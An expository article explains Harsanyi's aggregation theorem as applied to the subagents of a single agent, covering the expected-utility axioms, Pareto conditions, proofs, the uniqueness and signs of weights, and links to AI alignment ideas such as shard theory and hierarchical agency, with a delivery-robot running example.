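# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applied to the subagents of one agent

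## What does Harsanyi's theorem say, and how does it apply inside one agent?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how the preferences of several parties can combine into a single set of preferences. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that a group and each of its members have preferences about risky options, and that all these preferences satisfy four axioms of consistency. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then there is a fixed weight for each member such that the group always prefers the option with the higher weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

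Harsanyi's theorem was about a society, but later writers have applied it to other groups, including the parts of a single agent, such as a mind or a machine. In this version, *subagents* take the place of society's members. A subagent is a part of an agent that has its own preferences over outcomes. The *whole* takes the place of society. It is the composite agent that the subagents make up, and its preferences are those its choices reveal.

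### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything any party cares about. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, treats each outcome as a complete history of the world. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If rain and sunshine are equally likely, then leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with equal chances of a wet walk and a dry one. Taking the umbrella is also a lottery, in which a dry walk has probability 1.

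In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions. The usual modern version has four conditions, called the *expected-utility axioms*.

**Completeness** requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. To show why this can be doubted, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* compares two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better, which is different from judging them equally good, and this violates completeness. If an agent's preferences simply are its choices, as one tradition in economics has it, completeness holds automatically because the agent has to pick something, but it isn't guaranteed if preferences are judgements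 that lie behind the choices.

**Transitivity.** If the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C. Gustafsson (2022) describes how someone who violates this axiom can lose money. A person who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A. The person now has A again, but less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson defends all the axioms with arguments of this kind.

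**Continuity.** If the agent ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B to the agent. Many people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a minute chance that a car kills them, even though they would deny that any gamble with death as a possible result could be worth $10.

Under **independence**, mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two lotteries never changes which of them the agent prefers. The best-known problem for this axiom comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500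 prize. Within each pair, the two options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so under independence those tickets should make no difference to the choice.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four axioms exactly when a *utility function* describes its preferences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number times its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0, Cardiff is 1, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4, and the traveller's choices would be the same. The zero and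 the unit are therefore arbitrary, and two agents' utilities have no common scale until somebody supplies one.

Hänni calls the result purely behavioural, since the agent need not contain anything built like a utility maximiser, or even have the concept of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a related objection from several philosophers, that an agent does not have a utility function just because one represents its preferences, since other representations fit the same preferences. Likewise, if a composite agent's preferences fit a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities, it does not follow that anything inside the agent adds those utilities up.

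### The statement

Let an agent have m subagents, and suppose three things.

1. Each subagent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, so that subagent i has a utility function u_i.
2. The whole's preferences satisfy them as well, so that the whole has a utility function U.
3. *Pareto indifference* holds: if every subagent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. (The name honours the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

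Then there are constants c and w1, ..., wm such that, for every outcome,

U = c + w1·u1 + ... + wm·um.

The constant c does not affect any choice. The *weight* w_i is how much the whole's utility rises when u_i rises by one unit and the other subagents' utilities stay the same.

Axiom 1 applies the standard requirements of decision theory to each subagent, and Axiom 2 applies them to the whole agent. The third axiom, Pareto indifference, has surprisingly strong consequences, though it looks like the mildest of the three. For example, a delivery robot might have two subagents. The first has utility 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The second has utility 1 if the battery ends the day charged and 0 otherwise.

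| Outcome | u1 (on time) | u2 (charged) | U = 2·u1 + u2 | U with a bonus for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, flat battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On time, flat battery | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Late, charged battery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On time, charged battery | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose a fair coin decides between a day on which everything goes right and a day on which everything goes wrong. In a second lottery, the coin decides which one of the two subagents gets what it wants. Each subagent has a half chance of success in either lottery, so both are indifferent, and Pareto indifference requires the whole agent to be indifferent too. The weighted sum in the fourth column meets this requirement because it gives both lotteries an expected utility of 1.5. The utility in the last column, where a designer has added a bonus for days on which both things go right, gives the first lottery 2 and the second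 1.5. A robot with that utility function satisfies all four axioms, but it has a preference that neither subagent shares, so no weighted sum of the subagents' utilities can represent its preferences.

So Pareto indifference alone rules out caring whether the subagents succeed together or separately. The general proof is a page of linear algebra showing that if U were not a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities plus a constant, the agent would prefer one lottery to another even though every subagent was indifferent between them.

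Pareto indifference does not determine the sign of the weights. Hänni points out that a whole with U = −(u1 + u2) satisfies it, although this whole works against both its subagents. Harsanyi remarked in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate. The usual addition is *strong Pareto*: if no subagent prefers the second of two lotteries and at least one prefers the first, then the whole prefers the first. With strong Pareto, all the weights are positive, according to Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, a one-page condensation of a version by the economist John Weymark.

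### From welfare economics to the parts of an agent

Harsanyi was writing for welfare economists, who at the time allowed a judgement about social welfare to take almost any mathematical form. They generally agreed only that welfare should go up when somebody gains and nobody loses. Under Harsanyi's theorem, only the weights remain to be chosen. The "social" preferences in his postulates are one individual's judgements about what is good for society. The aggregate preferences therefore already belonged to one person, and the subagent reading treats the members being aggregated as parts of that person too, rather than as other people.

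Harsanyi also granted that real people break the axioms, for example out of a love of danger, and in such cases he was willing to use the preferences they would show under ideal conditions instead. That may be acceptable to an economist who wants to know what would be good for people, but it is little help for predicting what a composite agent will do, because that depends on the agent's actual preferences.

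Most of the later philosophical debate was about whether a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities counts as utilitarianism, since these utilities might not measure well-being. The economist Amartya Sen and Weymark thought it does not. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves calls theirs the dominant view and argues that the dispute is about words. Most of this debate can be set aside inside one agent, as long as the question is what the whole agent prefers. The utilities then only have to represent the subagents' preferences, and there is no need to claim that a subagent fares well or badly.

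In AI, the theorem was first applied to systems meant to serve many people. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post argues that such an AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because an expected-utility maximiser that did anything else could choose an option that every person likes less than another. Commenters replied that people need to accept the theorem's conclusion only if they accept its premises, and one pointed out that the post had left out a premise, that the people and their preferences are fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further. It counts the aggregation of many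 people's preferences among the standard assumptions of alignment research, rejects it, and denies that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. If this is right, we can't assume that a capable AI will satisfy even the expected-utility axioms.

Hänni is partly interested in "hierarchical agency" (agents made up of agents), and his note lists cases where the theorem might apply. These include alien species with common goals, the European Union, a country, a family, a person acting for their own future selves, a person torn between several moral theories, and an AI agent acting for a collection of humans. He hedges the list heavily, writing that it is unclear whether a moral theory such as deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) corresponds to any rational ranking of ways the universe could be. He also suspects that some wholes are "more than sums of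 their subagents", meaning that they have preferences they don't hold on behalf of any part, and he thinks this is likely when the whole is a human mind. This second doubt is the more serious one for applying the theorem to subagents, because the human mind is the composite agent people know best, and it fails Pareto indifference if Hänni is right.

### What could count as a subagent

The definition asks for a part with preferences over outcomes, and at least three things in an AI system might fit it.

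The clearest candidate for a subagent is a module with its own reward, the numerical score that training pushes a system to increase. A designer might train one module for speed and another for safety, and let both influence what the system does. If each reward function scores complete outcomes, ranking lotteries by expected reward automatically satisfies the axioms. But a trained module may have learned to pursue something other than its reward, so its own preferences may not satisfy them.

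Personas fit the theorem less closely. Language models can write in the voice of many characters, and one character may consistently favour outcomes that another rejects. But a model often speaks as one persona at a time. Its behaviour may then be closer to following each persona's preferences in turn than to a compromise among them, in which case it need not have one stable set of preferences for the theorem to describe.

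Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* as an account of how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a *shard* as an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and certain situations activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to spend time with the friend, grow stronger and generalise. According to the *shard theory* entry on the forum LessWrong, artificial networks have shards too, and in large networks some could be sophisticated enough to be well modelled as negotiating with each other.

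Shards still don't fit the theorem well, because Harsanyi's weights are constant while a shard has influence only in some situations. A shard may have a complete ranking of lotteries that shows only when something triggers it. Or it may have no ranking outside its own situations, in which case it violates the completeness axiom and has no utility function u_i to put in the sum.

### The premises that can fail

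The three stated premises bring several unstated ones with them. A composite agent could break any of these:

- **The subagents meet the axioms.** A part that influences behaviour without having a ranking of all lotteries has no utility function.
- **The whole meets the axioms.** It might be unable to rank some pairs of options, or it might give up independence in order to treat its subagents fairly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, name independence as the axiom that critics of the theorem have attacked most.
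- **Pareto indifference holds.** It fails if the whole cares about something that no subagent cares about, as the robot with the bonus does.
- **Everyone uses the same probabilities.** A lottery comes with its probabilities attached. Where subagents must form their own beliefs about what will happen, the theorem does not carry over, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain.
- **The set of subagents and their preferences stay fixed.** Training can create parts, remove them or change what they favour, and the passage of time alone can shift the preferences of a part that discounts the future.
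- **The preferences cover every lottery over the outcomes.** That includes lotteries the agent will never meet, so a record of its actual choices can support this premise but cannot establish it.

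## Why does the weighted sum follow from the premises?

The robot with a bonus for doing both of its jobs has a preference that neither subagent shares. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem shows how to find such a preference in any composite agent whose utility is not a weighted sum. Hänni gives a short proof for a finite list of outcomes, modelled on one by the economist Peter Hammond. It needs only some algebra and the geometry of right angles.

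### Utilities and lotteries as vectors

A vector, for this purpose, is a list of numbers in a fixed order. Put the robot's four outcomes in the order "both" (parcel on time, battery charged), "delivered only", "charged only" and "neither". The delivery subagent and the battery subagent then have the utilities

u1 = (1, 1, 0, 0) and u2 = (1, 0, 1, 0).

A lottery is also a vector, with one probability for each outcome. A fair coin flip between "both" and "neither" is (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). A subagent's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. This sum is the dot product of the utility vector and the lottery, written u1·p for subagent 1 and a lottery p. Two vectors are at right angles when their dot product is zero. In two or three dimensions this is the ordinary right angle, and the same algebra applies with four outcomes.

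Suppose the robot swaps lottery p for lottery q. The difference d = q − p records how much probability each outcome gains or loses. The entries of d add up to zero because the probabilities in p and in q each add up to 1, so d is at right angles to the constant vector u0 = (1, 1, 1, 1). If a subagent has utility vector u, the swap changes its expected utility by u·d, so it is indifferent between p and q exactly when u is at right angles to d.

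A swap that leaves both of the robot's subagents indifferent must therefore be at right angles to u0, u1 and u2. If its entries are (a, b, c, e), the three conditions are a + b + c + e = 0, a + b = 0 and a + c = 0. So b and c both equal −a, and e equals a. Apart from its size and sign, only one vector fits:

w = (1, −1, −1, 1).

The weights are written w1, ..., wm, and w without a subscript is a vector orthogonal to the constant vector and to every subagent's vector. Moving along w takes equal amounts of probability from the two outcomes with a single success and splits the total equally between "both" and "neither".

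### A whole that values only "both"

Let the whole have utility U = (1, 0, 0, 0), so that it cares only whether both jobs get done. Start from the uniform lottery, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/4. Adding a quarter of w turns it into the coin flip between "both" and "neither". Subtracting a quarter of w turns it into the coin flip between the two single successes. The expected utilities are:

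| Lottery | u1 | u2 | U = (1, 0, 0, 0) | U = 2·u1 + u2 = (3, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" or "neither" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| All four equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/2 |
| One single success or the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |

Each subagent is indifferent among all three lotteries. The whole agent that values only "both" ranks them strictly, so it violates Pareto indifference. The whole agent with utility 2·u1 + u2 is indifferent among them, as its subagents are.

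The first whole's utility splits into a part that the subagents account for and a part that they don't:

(1, 0, 0, 0) = −1/4 + (1/2)·u1 + (1/2)·u2 + (1/4)·w.

Without the last term, this would be a weighted sum with equal weights. One could read this leftover term as the whole agent's own preference. The utility with a bonus for both jobs, (4, 2, 1, 0), equals 2·u1 + u2 + (1, 0, 0, 0), so it has the same leftover term.

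### The general proof

Suppose there are n outcomes and m subagents with utility vectors u1, ..., um. Let u0 be the vector of n ones, and let U be the whole agent's utility vector.

1. Collect every vector of the form c0·u0 + c1·u1 + ... + cm·um, where the coefficients can be any real numbers. Call this collection S. The theorem's conclusion is that U lies in S.
2. Split U into two parts, U = s + w, where s lies in S and w is at right angles to everything in S. Such a split always exists. The vector s is the point of S nearest to U, just as the foot of a plumb line is the point of the floor nearest to the hand that holds it.
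3. Take the uniform lottery μ, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/n, and let ν = μ + ε·w for a small positive number ε. The entries of ν add up to 1 because w is at right angles to u0. None of them is negative if ε is small enough, because μ gives every outcome some probability to lose. So ν is a lottery.
4. Swapping μ for ν changes subagent i's expected utility by ε times ui·w, which is zero. Every subagent is therefore indifferent between μ and ν.
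5. By Pareto indifference the whole is indifferent too, so U·w = 0.
6. But U·w = s·w + w·w, and s·w is zero, so U·w is equal to w·w. This is the sum of the squares of w's entries, which is zero only if every entry is zero.

So there is no leftover, and U = s. Written out, that is U = c + w1·u1 + ... + wm·um.

Conversely, if no subagent's expected utility changes, then no weighted sum of those expected utilities changes either. Pareto indifference therefore holds if and only if the whole's utility has this form. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) state this result in *A note on affine aggregation*.

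Steps 4 and 5 use the expected-utility axioms. Each subagent satisfies them, so a swap changes its expected utility by a dot product. The same holds for U, because the whole agent satisfies them too. The choice of μ and ν in step 3 relies on two of the unstated premises, that preferences cover every lottery and that everyone uses the same probabilities.

### Two other routes to the same result

The proof can seem unmotivated because the uniform lottery is introduced without explanation and not used again. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin 1989) gives a proof that is easier to picture. Plot each of the robot's lotteries as a point in a square, with the delivery subagent's expected utility along one side and the battery subagent's along the other. The four outcomes are the corners. Under Pareto indifference, two lotteries at the same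 point must have the same value for the whole, so the whole's expected utility can be drawn as a height above each point. Mixing two lotteries mixes their points and their heights in the same proportions, which is possible only if the heights form a flat, perhaps tilted, surface. The whole's expected utility is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the two subagents' expected utilities.

With the bonus for both jobs, the heights at the four corners are 0, 2, 1 and 4. No flat surface passes through all of them, because the centre of the square would have height 2 along one diagonal and 1.5 along the other. Coulhon and Mongin's argument also works with infinitely many outcomes, where the step that starts from the uniform lottery can fail.

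Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get by with almost no mathematics. They divide fruit between two people, Ann and Bob, but the same reasoning works for the robot. Both subagents are indifferent between the two coin flips, so the whole must be as well:

U(both) + U(neither) = U(delivered only) + U(charged only).

If U(neither) is set to 0, doing both jobs is worth the sum of doing each alone. This covers the four outcomes in which each job is either fully done or not done. For outcomes in between, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the definition of utility. Suppose a slightly late parcel has utility 0.6 for the delivery subagent. With a flat battery, this outcome is as good for both subagents as a lottery with a 0.6 chance of "delivered only" and a 0.4 chance of "neither". The whole agent must then also be indifferent between the outcome and the lottery, so the outcome is worth 0.6 times U(delivered only).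 The weight on the delivery subagent is the value to the whole agent of moving that subagent from its worst outcome to its best while the other stays at its worst.

Coulhon and Mongin find that Harsanyi's own argument of 1955 "lacked definiteness" and that the version he published in 1977 contains a mistake. One step there multiplies utilities by a negative factor, which is valid only after the zero point has been moved inside the set of utilities that lotteries can reach. Harsanyi also assumed, without stating it, that for each member there are two lotteries between which everyone is indifferent except that member. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin credit Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border with showing that the theorem does not need this assumption. Border's proof, in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), uses a plane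 that separates two sets of vectors. Hänni's projection doesn't need the assumption either. The theorem holds despite the flaws in Harsanyi's proofs, and it applies even to a composite agent whose subagents overlap or duplicate each other.

### When the theorem rules something out

The proof gives a contradiction only if U can have a leftover part. Sometimes it can't, because S already contains every possible utility function.

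Call a group of subagents *independent* if none of their utilities is a constant plus a weighted sum of the others'. With k independent subagents, the vectors in S have k + 1 dimensions, one for each subagent and one for the constant. A utility function on n outcomes is any list of n numbers, so all the utility functions together have n dimensions. This agrees with a general rule in Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, that the space of utility functions has one dimension more than the set of lotteries. (The lotteries over the robot's four outcomes form a solid tetrahedron, which has three dimensions.) The whole must therefore satisfy

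n − 1 − k

separate equations, and if this number is zero, any utility function at all satisfies Pareto indifference. The theorem restricts the whole only when the outcomes outnumber the independent subagents by at least two.

The robot has four outcomes and two independent subagents, so Pareto indifference restricts U by a single equation, U·w = 0. With one fewer outcome, the restriction disappears. If "neither" is impossible, perhaps because the robot always has time for at least one job, the vectors become u1 = (1, 1, 0) and u2 = (1, 0, 1). A whole that values only "both" then has U = (1, 0, 0), which equals −1 + u1 + u2, a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1. This preference violated Pareto indifference with four outcomes but satisfies it with three, because the coin flip that exposed the violation needed "neither" as one of its results.

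Adding a subagent can have the same effect. Suppose the four-outcome robot has a third subagent with utility (1, 0, 0, 0), which values only the outcome where both jobs are done. With three independent subagents and four outcomes, no equations constrain the robot's utility function. The theorem still holds, but the robot can have any utility function. So the claim that a composite agent satisfies Pareto indifference is informative only if its subagents are specified and few compared with the number of outcomes.

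The weighted sum restricts the whole agent's utility function whenever there are more outcomes than subagents plus one. Most agents easily meet this condition, because the number of outcomes grows very quickly. If a robot has ten jobs, each of which it either does or doesn't do, there are 1,024 outcomes, so specifying an arbitrary utility function takes 1,024 numbers. If the robot has ten subagents that each care about one job, a weighted sum takes only eleven numbers, the ten weights and the constant. The whole's utility function must therefore satisfy 1,013 equations.

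### The signs of the weights

The projection argument does not guarantee positive coefficients, so an agent with U = −u1 − u2, which works against its subagents, still satisfies the indifference condition. To rule out such an agent, the Pareto condition must cover preferences as well as indifference.

*Pareto weak preference* requires the whole to rank p at least as high as q whenever every subagent does. De Meyer and Mongin show that this holds exactly when the whole's utility is a weighted sum with no negative weights. Hänni's proof of the harder direction uses a separating plane instead of the perpendicular. The vectors that equal a constant plus a combination of the subagents' vectors with no negative weights form a cone. If U lay outside the cone, a plane would separate them, so some vector v would have a negative dot product with U and a dot product of zero or more with every vector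 in the cone. The cone contains both u0 and −u0, so v must be at right angles to u0, and probability can therefore be shifted along v. The shift would lower the whole's expected utility without lowering any subagent's, contrary to the condition. For the robot with U = −u1 − u2, one such v is (1, 0, 0, −1), which moves probability from "neither" to "both", so both subagents gain while the whole loses.

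Pareto weak preference still allows a zero weight. For example, a whole with U = u1 satisfies it but ignores the battery subagent entirely. Strong Pareto excludes this case, because if the battery subagent prefers one lottery to another and every other subagent is indifferent, the whole must share the battery subagent's preference. Pareto indifference and strong Pareto both hold exactly when the whole's utility is a weighted sum with only positive weights.

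| Condition | Weights that can represent the whole |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Any signs |
| Pareto weak preference | None negative |
| Pareto indifference and strong Pareto | All positive |
| Weak Pareto, if the subagents agree on some pair of lotteries | None negative, at least one positive |

The last row concerns *weak Pareto*, which economists often regard as the least controversial condition. It requires only that the whole prefer p to q whenever every subagent does. De Meyer and Mongin give two small examples in which it places no constraint on the whole's preferences, because the subagents never all prefer one lottery to another.

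In robot terms, the first example has one subagent that wants the battery charged and another that wants it flat. They never both prefer one lottery to another, so weak Pareto never applies, and the whole can care only about the parcel, which matters to neither of them. Strong Pareto never applies either, since whatever one subagent gains the other loses. Only Pareto indifference rules this out, so strong Pareto cannot replace it as a premise.

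In the second example, one subagent wants the battery charged and the other is indifferent to everything. Again, the two never both prefer the same lottery. The whole can want the battery flat without violating weak Pareto or Pareto indifference, and the first subagent must then have a negative weight. A single subagent with no preferences makes weak Pareto empty, and a composite agent could easily have one, such as a module that is switched off. Strong Pareto rules out a whole that wants the battery flat.

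De Meyer and Mongin handle both cases by adding a condition of minimal agreement, which requires at least one pair of lotteries that all the subagents strictly rank the same way. The two subagents of the original robot meet this condition, since both prefer "both" to "neither". Given minimal agreement, weak Pareto implies the weighted sum without Pareto indifference as a separate premise. So does strong Pareto, which also makes the weights positive.

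### When the weights are unique

Since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so is the size of the weight that multiplies it. If the delivery subagent's utility runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight in the same utility function for the whole agent falls to a tenth. Multiplying the whole agent's utility by a positive number multiplies every weight by that number. Hänni notes that Harsanyi's theorem, applied to a "group" of one member, proves that preferences determine a utility function except for its zero and unit.

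Once the units are fixed, the weights are unique exactly when the subagents are independent. Coulhon and Mongin prove that the subagents are independent exactly when, for each one, there are two lotteries between which only that subagent has a preference. Pivato calls this condition *independent prospects*, and Harsanyi assumed it without saying so.

Half of Coulhon and Mongin's argument uses Harsanyi's theorem itself. Suppose the requirement fails for some subagent, so that it is indifferent whenever all the others are. Pareto indifference then holds with that subagent in the place of the whole agent, so by the theorem its utility is a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant. The subagents are therefore not independent.

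The robot's two subagents pass the test. Only the delivery subagent cares about the difference between "delivered only" and "neither", so the gap between the whole's utilities for these outcomes gives w1. For the utility (3, 2, 1, 0), that gap is 2, so w1 = 2. The gap between "charged only" and "neither" likewise gives w2 = 1.

Now add a third subagent that counts how many jobs the robot has done, with utility u3 = u1 + u2 = (2, 1, 1, 0). The whole's utility (3, 2, 1, 0) is still 2·u1 + u2. But it is also u1 + u3, with no weight on the battery subagent, and it is 2·u3 − u2, with a negative weight on the battery subagent and none on the delivery subagent. In general it equals

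(2 − t)·u1 + (1 − t)·u2 + t·u3

for any number t. All these sums describe the same whole, which makes the same choices. None of its behaviour could show which of them is correct, and so there is no fact about how much it "really" weighs the battery subagent, unless something other than its preferences settles the matter.

If one subagent has the utility u2 and another has −u2, the whole's preferences depend only on the difference between their weights. Weights of 2 and 1 give the same preferences as weights of 101 and 100, so you cannot tell from the whole's preferences whether the subagents are both weak or are both strong and nearly cancel out.

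Coulhon and Mongin suggest a partial remedy, keeping a largest possible independent set of subagents and giving the others a weight of zero. The remaining weights are then unique. But the robot with three subagents has three such sets, which give the three sums above. Coulhon and Mongin call it "slippery" to argue that the choice doesn't matter because every set contains the same information.

Dependence also complicates the claim about positive weights. With t = 1/2, the weights on the three subagents are 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2, all positive, but with t = 2 one of them is negative. Strong Pareto therefore guarantees only that at least one of the sets of weights that fit the whole is all positive. Coulhon and Mongin wrote in 1989 that in some cases of dependence every fitting set would contain a zero or negative weight, but a proof that Mongin published with De Meyer in 1995 shows that an all-positive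 set always exists.

All these results concern one fixed list of utilities. If the subagents' preferences change, Harsanyi's theorem supplies a new set of weights, which may differ from the old one. A designer could ask for more by fixing in advance a rule that turns any list of subagents' utility functions, units included, into a ranking of lotteries for the whole. Mongin proves that a single set of weights then serves for every list if there are at least three outcomes, the ranking always satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference, and the ranking of any two lotteries depends only on the utilities that the subagents assign to those two. The weights are unique up to a common positive factor, even if the agent's actual subagents are dependent, because the rule must also cover lists in which all but two subagents are indifferent to everything. The rankings for those lists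 fix the ratio between the two remaining weights.

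## What does a weighted sum force on the whole agent, and what does it leave open?

If a robot has the utility 2·u1 + u2, this determines every trade-off it will make between delivering parcels and charging its battery. Its preferences leave open how the robot works inside, whether it has other subagents, and what happens to the weights if one of the subagents changes.

### Fixed rates of exchange

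A late parcel with a charged battery is worth 1 to this robot. A chance p of an on-time parcel, with a flat battery whether or not the parcel is on time, is worth 2p. The robot therefore gives up a sure charge for any chance of on-time delivery above one half. It will trade two percentage points of charging chance for one of on-time delivery chance, whether the parcel was already 95% likely to arrive on time or only 5%.

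Nothing else at stake can change this rate. Suppose the robot has a third subagent that wants the warehouse floor clean. If both options leave the floor in the same state, the third subagent's term adds the same number to each, so the threshold stays at one half whether the floor is spotless or flooded. People are often less willing to give up a sure thing when the rest of the day has gone badly. If the robot behaved that way, it would prefer one lottery to another in some case where all three subagents were indifferent between them.

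A weighted sum also gives a subagent no extra weight for having been neglected. If the battery subagent's utility is the number of days that end with a full charge, a full charge on the tenth day adds the same amount to the sum whether the previous nine days all ended with one or none did.

The rate is constant in units of utility, but not necessarily in physical units. Suppose u2 is the square root of the fraction of charge in the battery. The first quarter of the charge then raises u2 from 0 to 0.5, while the last quarter raises it only from 0.87 to 1. The robot will give up 25 percentage points of delivery chance for the first quarter and about 7 for the last. This curvature has to come from the battery subagent, whose own choices between lotteries reveal it, and the whole agent cannot add any more.

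A weighted sum also doesn't allow a veto. Suppose a safety subagent has utility 1 if nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 1,000. To turn a certain late delivery into a certain on-time one, the robot will accept any added risk of injury below 1 in 500. A larger weight lowers this limit but never to zero. A robot that put safety strictly first, and considered delivery only to break ties, would violate the continuity axiom. Mongin shows that if the whole agent gives up continuity but meets the other conditions of his version of the theorem, there are still weights such that it prefers any lottery with a higher weighted sum. When two sums are equal, it may decide on other grounds. The safety-first robot fits this result, with all the weight on the safety subagent.

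The robot's bonus for doing both jobs failed because neither subagent shared it. A penalty for uneven success and a guarantee that every subagent gets something fail for the same reason. A designer who wants the robot to be fair to its subagents, for instance by tossing a coin between them, has to give up the independence axiom.

### Sums inside sums

The whole has a utility function, as each of its subagents does, so it can itself be a subagent of something larger. Suppose a warehouse controller has two subagents, the robot with utility U = 2·u1 + u2 and a lock with utility u3, which wants the doors shut at night. If the controller's utility is 3·U + u3, it is also

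6·u1 + 3·u2 + u3.

The weights multiply from one level to the next, so the controller has the same two-to-one rate between delivery and charging as the robot. Pareto indifference also holds across levels. If the delivery subagent, the battery subagent and the lock are all indifferent between two lotteries, then the robot is too, and therefore so is the controller.

Some people working on AI alignment want a theory with this property. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a lightly edited conversation with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematics of agents made up of agents, in which the objects at every level are of the same type. In his example of a theory that fails, lower-level agents vote and the result is a contract. A contract is not an agent, so the theory can't be applied again one level up.

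Harsanyi's theorem passes this test, but only because it assumes that the whole satisfies the expected-utility axioms. It does not explain how a collection of agents comes to satisfy them, and Kulveit has no satisfactory explanation either. In practice he counts a collection as an agent when attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

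A reader's review of the post gives an example of two agents that don't form a composite agent. The reviewer counts a choice as intended only if some beliefs and some utility function make it the single best option. In the example, two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each may have had a good reason, such as believing that the other would foresee and beat any definite choice. Together they have produced an even lottery over four outcomes. Its expected utility is the average of the four outcomes' utilities, which can't be higher than the best of them, so no utility function makes the lottery the single best option for the pair.

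Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts between levels, different beliefs at different levels, and the difference between a mind whose parts trust the whole and one with an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses most of them. A weighted sum has too little structure for this. It could represent suppression only as a small weight, and the size of a weight means little by itself.

### Weight and influence

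Rescaling a subagent's utility rescales its weight, so one can choose units that make every weight equal to 1, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note. The claim that the robot gives delivery twice the weight of charging therefore requires a convention about units, such as setting every subagent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1.

Even with that convention, a weight does not measure how often a subagent gets its way. Suppose the robot can take either of two routes:

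| Route | Chance of delivery | Chance of charge | 2·u1 + u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Past the charger | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The robot takes the route past the charger, as the battery subagent prefers, even though that subagent has half the delivery subagent's weight. This is because the choice of route makes a large difference to the battery and only a small one to the parcel. If every route delivered equally well for a month, the delivery subagent would not affect the choice of route that month.

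Influence therefore needs its own measure, which depends on the choices the agent actually faces. MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, provide one for artificial agents that learn from reward. They split the reward into components, have the agent learn a separate estimate of future reward for each, and compute how much each component affects the agent's decisions. They use the results to find faults in the design of agents and their training environments.

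### Do the utilities measure strength of interest?

Suppose that a subagent's interest in an outcome has a strength that could in principle be measured without looking at its choices between lotteries. Sen and Weymark denied that Harsanyi's theorem shows that the whole agent adds up these strengths.

Sen's objection is that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility mixes strength of interest with attitude to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it with well-being, and their numbers also apply to subagents. Suppose each of two subagents has a utility equal to the square root of its satisfaction, which makes it cautious about gambles with its satisfaction. One option gives each subagent a satisfaction of 5, and the other gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Total satisfaction is the same, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 for the even split and 3.2 for the uneven one. A whole agent that adds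 utilities will therefore choose the even split, and its apparent preference for equality comes entirely from its subagents' caution.

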